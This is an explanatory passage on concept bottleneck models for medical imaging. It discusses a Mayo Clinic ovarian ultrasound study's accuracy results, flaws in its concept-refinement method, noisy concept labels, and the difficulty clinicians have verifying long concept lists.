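In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) added a bottleneck to an existing model for ovarian ultrasound at the Mayo Clinic. They mapped the model's embeddings into the space of BiomedCLIP, which links medical images with text, and used the mapped embeddings to predict 34 concepts. The concepts came from clinical records and included ascites (fluid in the abdomen) and solid or cystic parts of a mass. They trained on 361 samples and tested on 164 similar ones and 644 that they describe as out-of-distribution.

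| Model | Accuracy, 164 similar samples | Accuracy, 644 others | AUROC, 644 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.890 | 0.730 | 0.840 |
| With the bottleneck | 0.850 | 0.740 | 0.839 |
| With the bottleneck, refined | 0.850 | 0.753 | 0.839 |

On the new samples, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points for the bottleneck model and 16 for the original, but most of this difference came from the bottleneck model's lower starting accuracy. The bottleneck model was only one point more accurate than the original on the new samples, or about six more correct answers out of 644. Refinement added roughly eight more correct answers. The AUROC did not change, so refinement may have improved the cut-off without improving the ranking of patients.

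The refinement method also weakens the link between scores and concepts. For each wrong prediction, an algorithm tries setting the most influential concepts to 0 or 1 until the diagnosis becomes correct. Thapa and colleagues then retrain the final layer on these altered scores. The algorithm does not require the new values to be true, so if a patient has no ascites but setting "ascites" to 1 produces the right diagnosis, the final layer learns from a false description of the patient. The researchers had experts review the changes. They do not say whether the held-out images used for refinement were separate from the test sets.

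They also don't report how accurate each concept score was, or how the 644 samples differ from the others. Diagnostic performance held up about as well with named concepts as without them. It is unknown whether the "ascites" score still indicated ascites, which an auditor would need to know.

### Scoring the concepts at each site

A hospital could obtain that result with modest effort by asking radiologists to label a few hundred local films for effusion, then calculating the score's sensitivity and false-positive rate. A discovered feature with a name such as "enlarged heart with a tortuous, calcified aorta" usually has no matching set of labels, so the hospital would have to create one for each feature it wanted to check. The main advantage of naming concepts in advance is that they are easier to check against labels, but this helps only if somebody does the scoring.

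The labels are often poor. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed the ten datasets that researchers use most often for concept bottlenecks. They judged the concepts to be subjective in four of the five medical datasets. CheXpert's labels are also noisy, and they are often missing because a report may not mention a finding. Labelling habits differ between hospitals too, so a comparison of two sites needs the same readers to label the films from both.

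Long lists of concepts are hard for people to check. In a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, 125 online participants recognised 72 per cent of the concepts in a photograph when they had 8 to consider, and 57 per cent when they had 32. The Mayo model has 34 concepts and KnoBo has 150. Radiologists would do better than online participants on medical images, but two medical students rated a sample of KnoBo's chest X-ray concepts at an average of only 2.8 out of 4 for how well they could be verified from an image.

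A list also leaves out concepts its makers did not think of. If it has no entry for chest drains, they can still affect a model's "pneumothorax" score, and a clinician has no drain score to inspect or correct. Sparse autoencoders can find such features without anyone naming them in advance, as PICASSO did with tissue folds. Researchers could then define the feature, label images for it at several hospitals, and add it to the list.
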